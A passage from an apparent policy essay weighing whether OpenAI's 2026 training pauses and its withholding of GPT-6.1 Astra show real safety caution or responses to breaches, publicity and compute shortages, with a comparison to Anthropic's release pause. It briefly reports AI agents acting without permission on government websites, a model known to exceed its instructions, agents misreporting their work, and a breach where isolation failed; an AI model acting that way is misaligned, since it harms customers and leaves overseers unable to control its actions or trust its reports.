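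The length of the expected delay may explain why OpenAI chose to wait in August. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a developer that stopped for two weeks while its rivals kept going would fall behind by about 9 percent, and one that stopped for a year would fall behind tenfold. OpenAI paused only part of its work, so it would have fallen behind less than a developer that stopped completely. This was a larger setback than caution had caused in earlier cases, but much smaller than the one Anthropic wanted to avoid, a pause of perhaps years.

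Karnofsky has been fairly open about how he would decide a case of that second kind. By Mowshowitz's account, he does not think Anthropic's inability to prevent the theft of its weights is a reason to slow down, even if a model has crossed the higher research threshold. That is a judgment about costs and benefits, and stating it openly is better than finding that the model has not crossed the threshold.

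These cases are few, and the public record may be biased in either direction. A company that wrongly judges a model safe may never reveal its doubts, whereas one that restricts a model usually announces it. But reporters and watchdogs look harder for lapses than for unannounced caution.

### Why OpenAI accepted the delays

OpenAI's costly decisions count against the idea that competition always pushes a developer to release. In September 2026 the company held back a finished product despite having strong rivals. These decisions are weaker evidence that it would be as cautious in other circumstances, because several things made caution more attractive than usual.

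OpenAI's two training pauses both followed security incidents, and neither began because of a worrying test result. The first came after the Hugging Face breach, and the second began within hours of OpenAI disclosing what its agents had done on government websites. The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra did begin with a test, but that decision came three days after the second pause, when releasing a model known to exceed its instructions would have looked reckless.

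Companies also faced intense public scrutiny. Siddiqui links OpenAI's interest in a slowdown to warnings from former researchers, resignations and the breaches. The Associated Press noted that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after OpenAI held the model back, as technology companies faced new pressure to be accountable for misuse. Trump had told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so federal pressure to pause seems to have come more from lawmakers than from the White House.

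Commercial pressure could have favored caution. When an agent misreports its work or acts without permission, customers suffer directly and may blame the company that sold it. Because some of this harm falls on the company's own business, the company should be willing to act on weaker evidence or at greater cost than it would to prevent harm to outsiders. A biological weapon would mostly harm people who had never paid for the model, and a company that gives less weight to that harm would need stronger evidence before acting. OpenAI's willingness to delay GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore a poor guide to what it would do about a model that customers liked but that also helped terrorists.

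The shortage of computing power may also have mattered. OpenAI was already turning away new Pro subscribers in September, and a company that can't serve all its customers loses less by postponing another model. But pausing training can leave computing power idle if the company can't readily use it to serve customers, so it is unclear how much the shortage reduced the loss from postponing.

OpenAI's safety staff may still have been sincere. The Hugging Face breach was bad publicity, but it also showed OpenAI that it had underestimated a model and that isolation could fail, so a company that cared only about safety should also have become more cautious afterwards. Distinguishing concern about safety from concern about publicity would require a long delay when no incident had occurred and few people were paying attention. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview comes closer, since it came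 three months before the breach, but it did not stop development.

Anthropic's November 2026 decision to pause the general release of new advanced models may be a better test. It came eleven days after the company's stock offering, when it could afford to wait, and less than two weeks after the public statement calling it unsafe. By early December the pause had lasted only a few days. It would be much stronger evidence of costly caution if it lasted for months while rivals kept releasing models.
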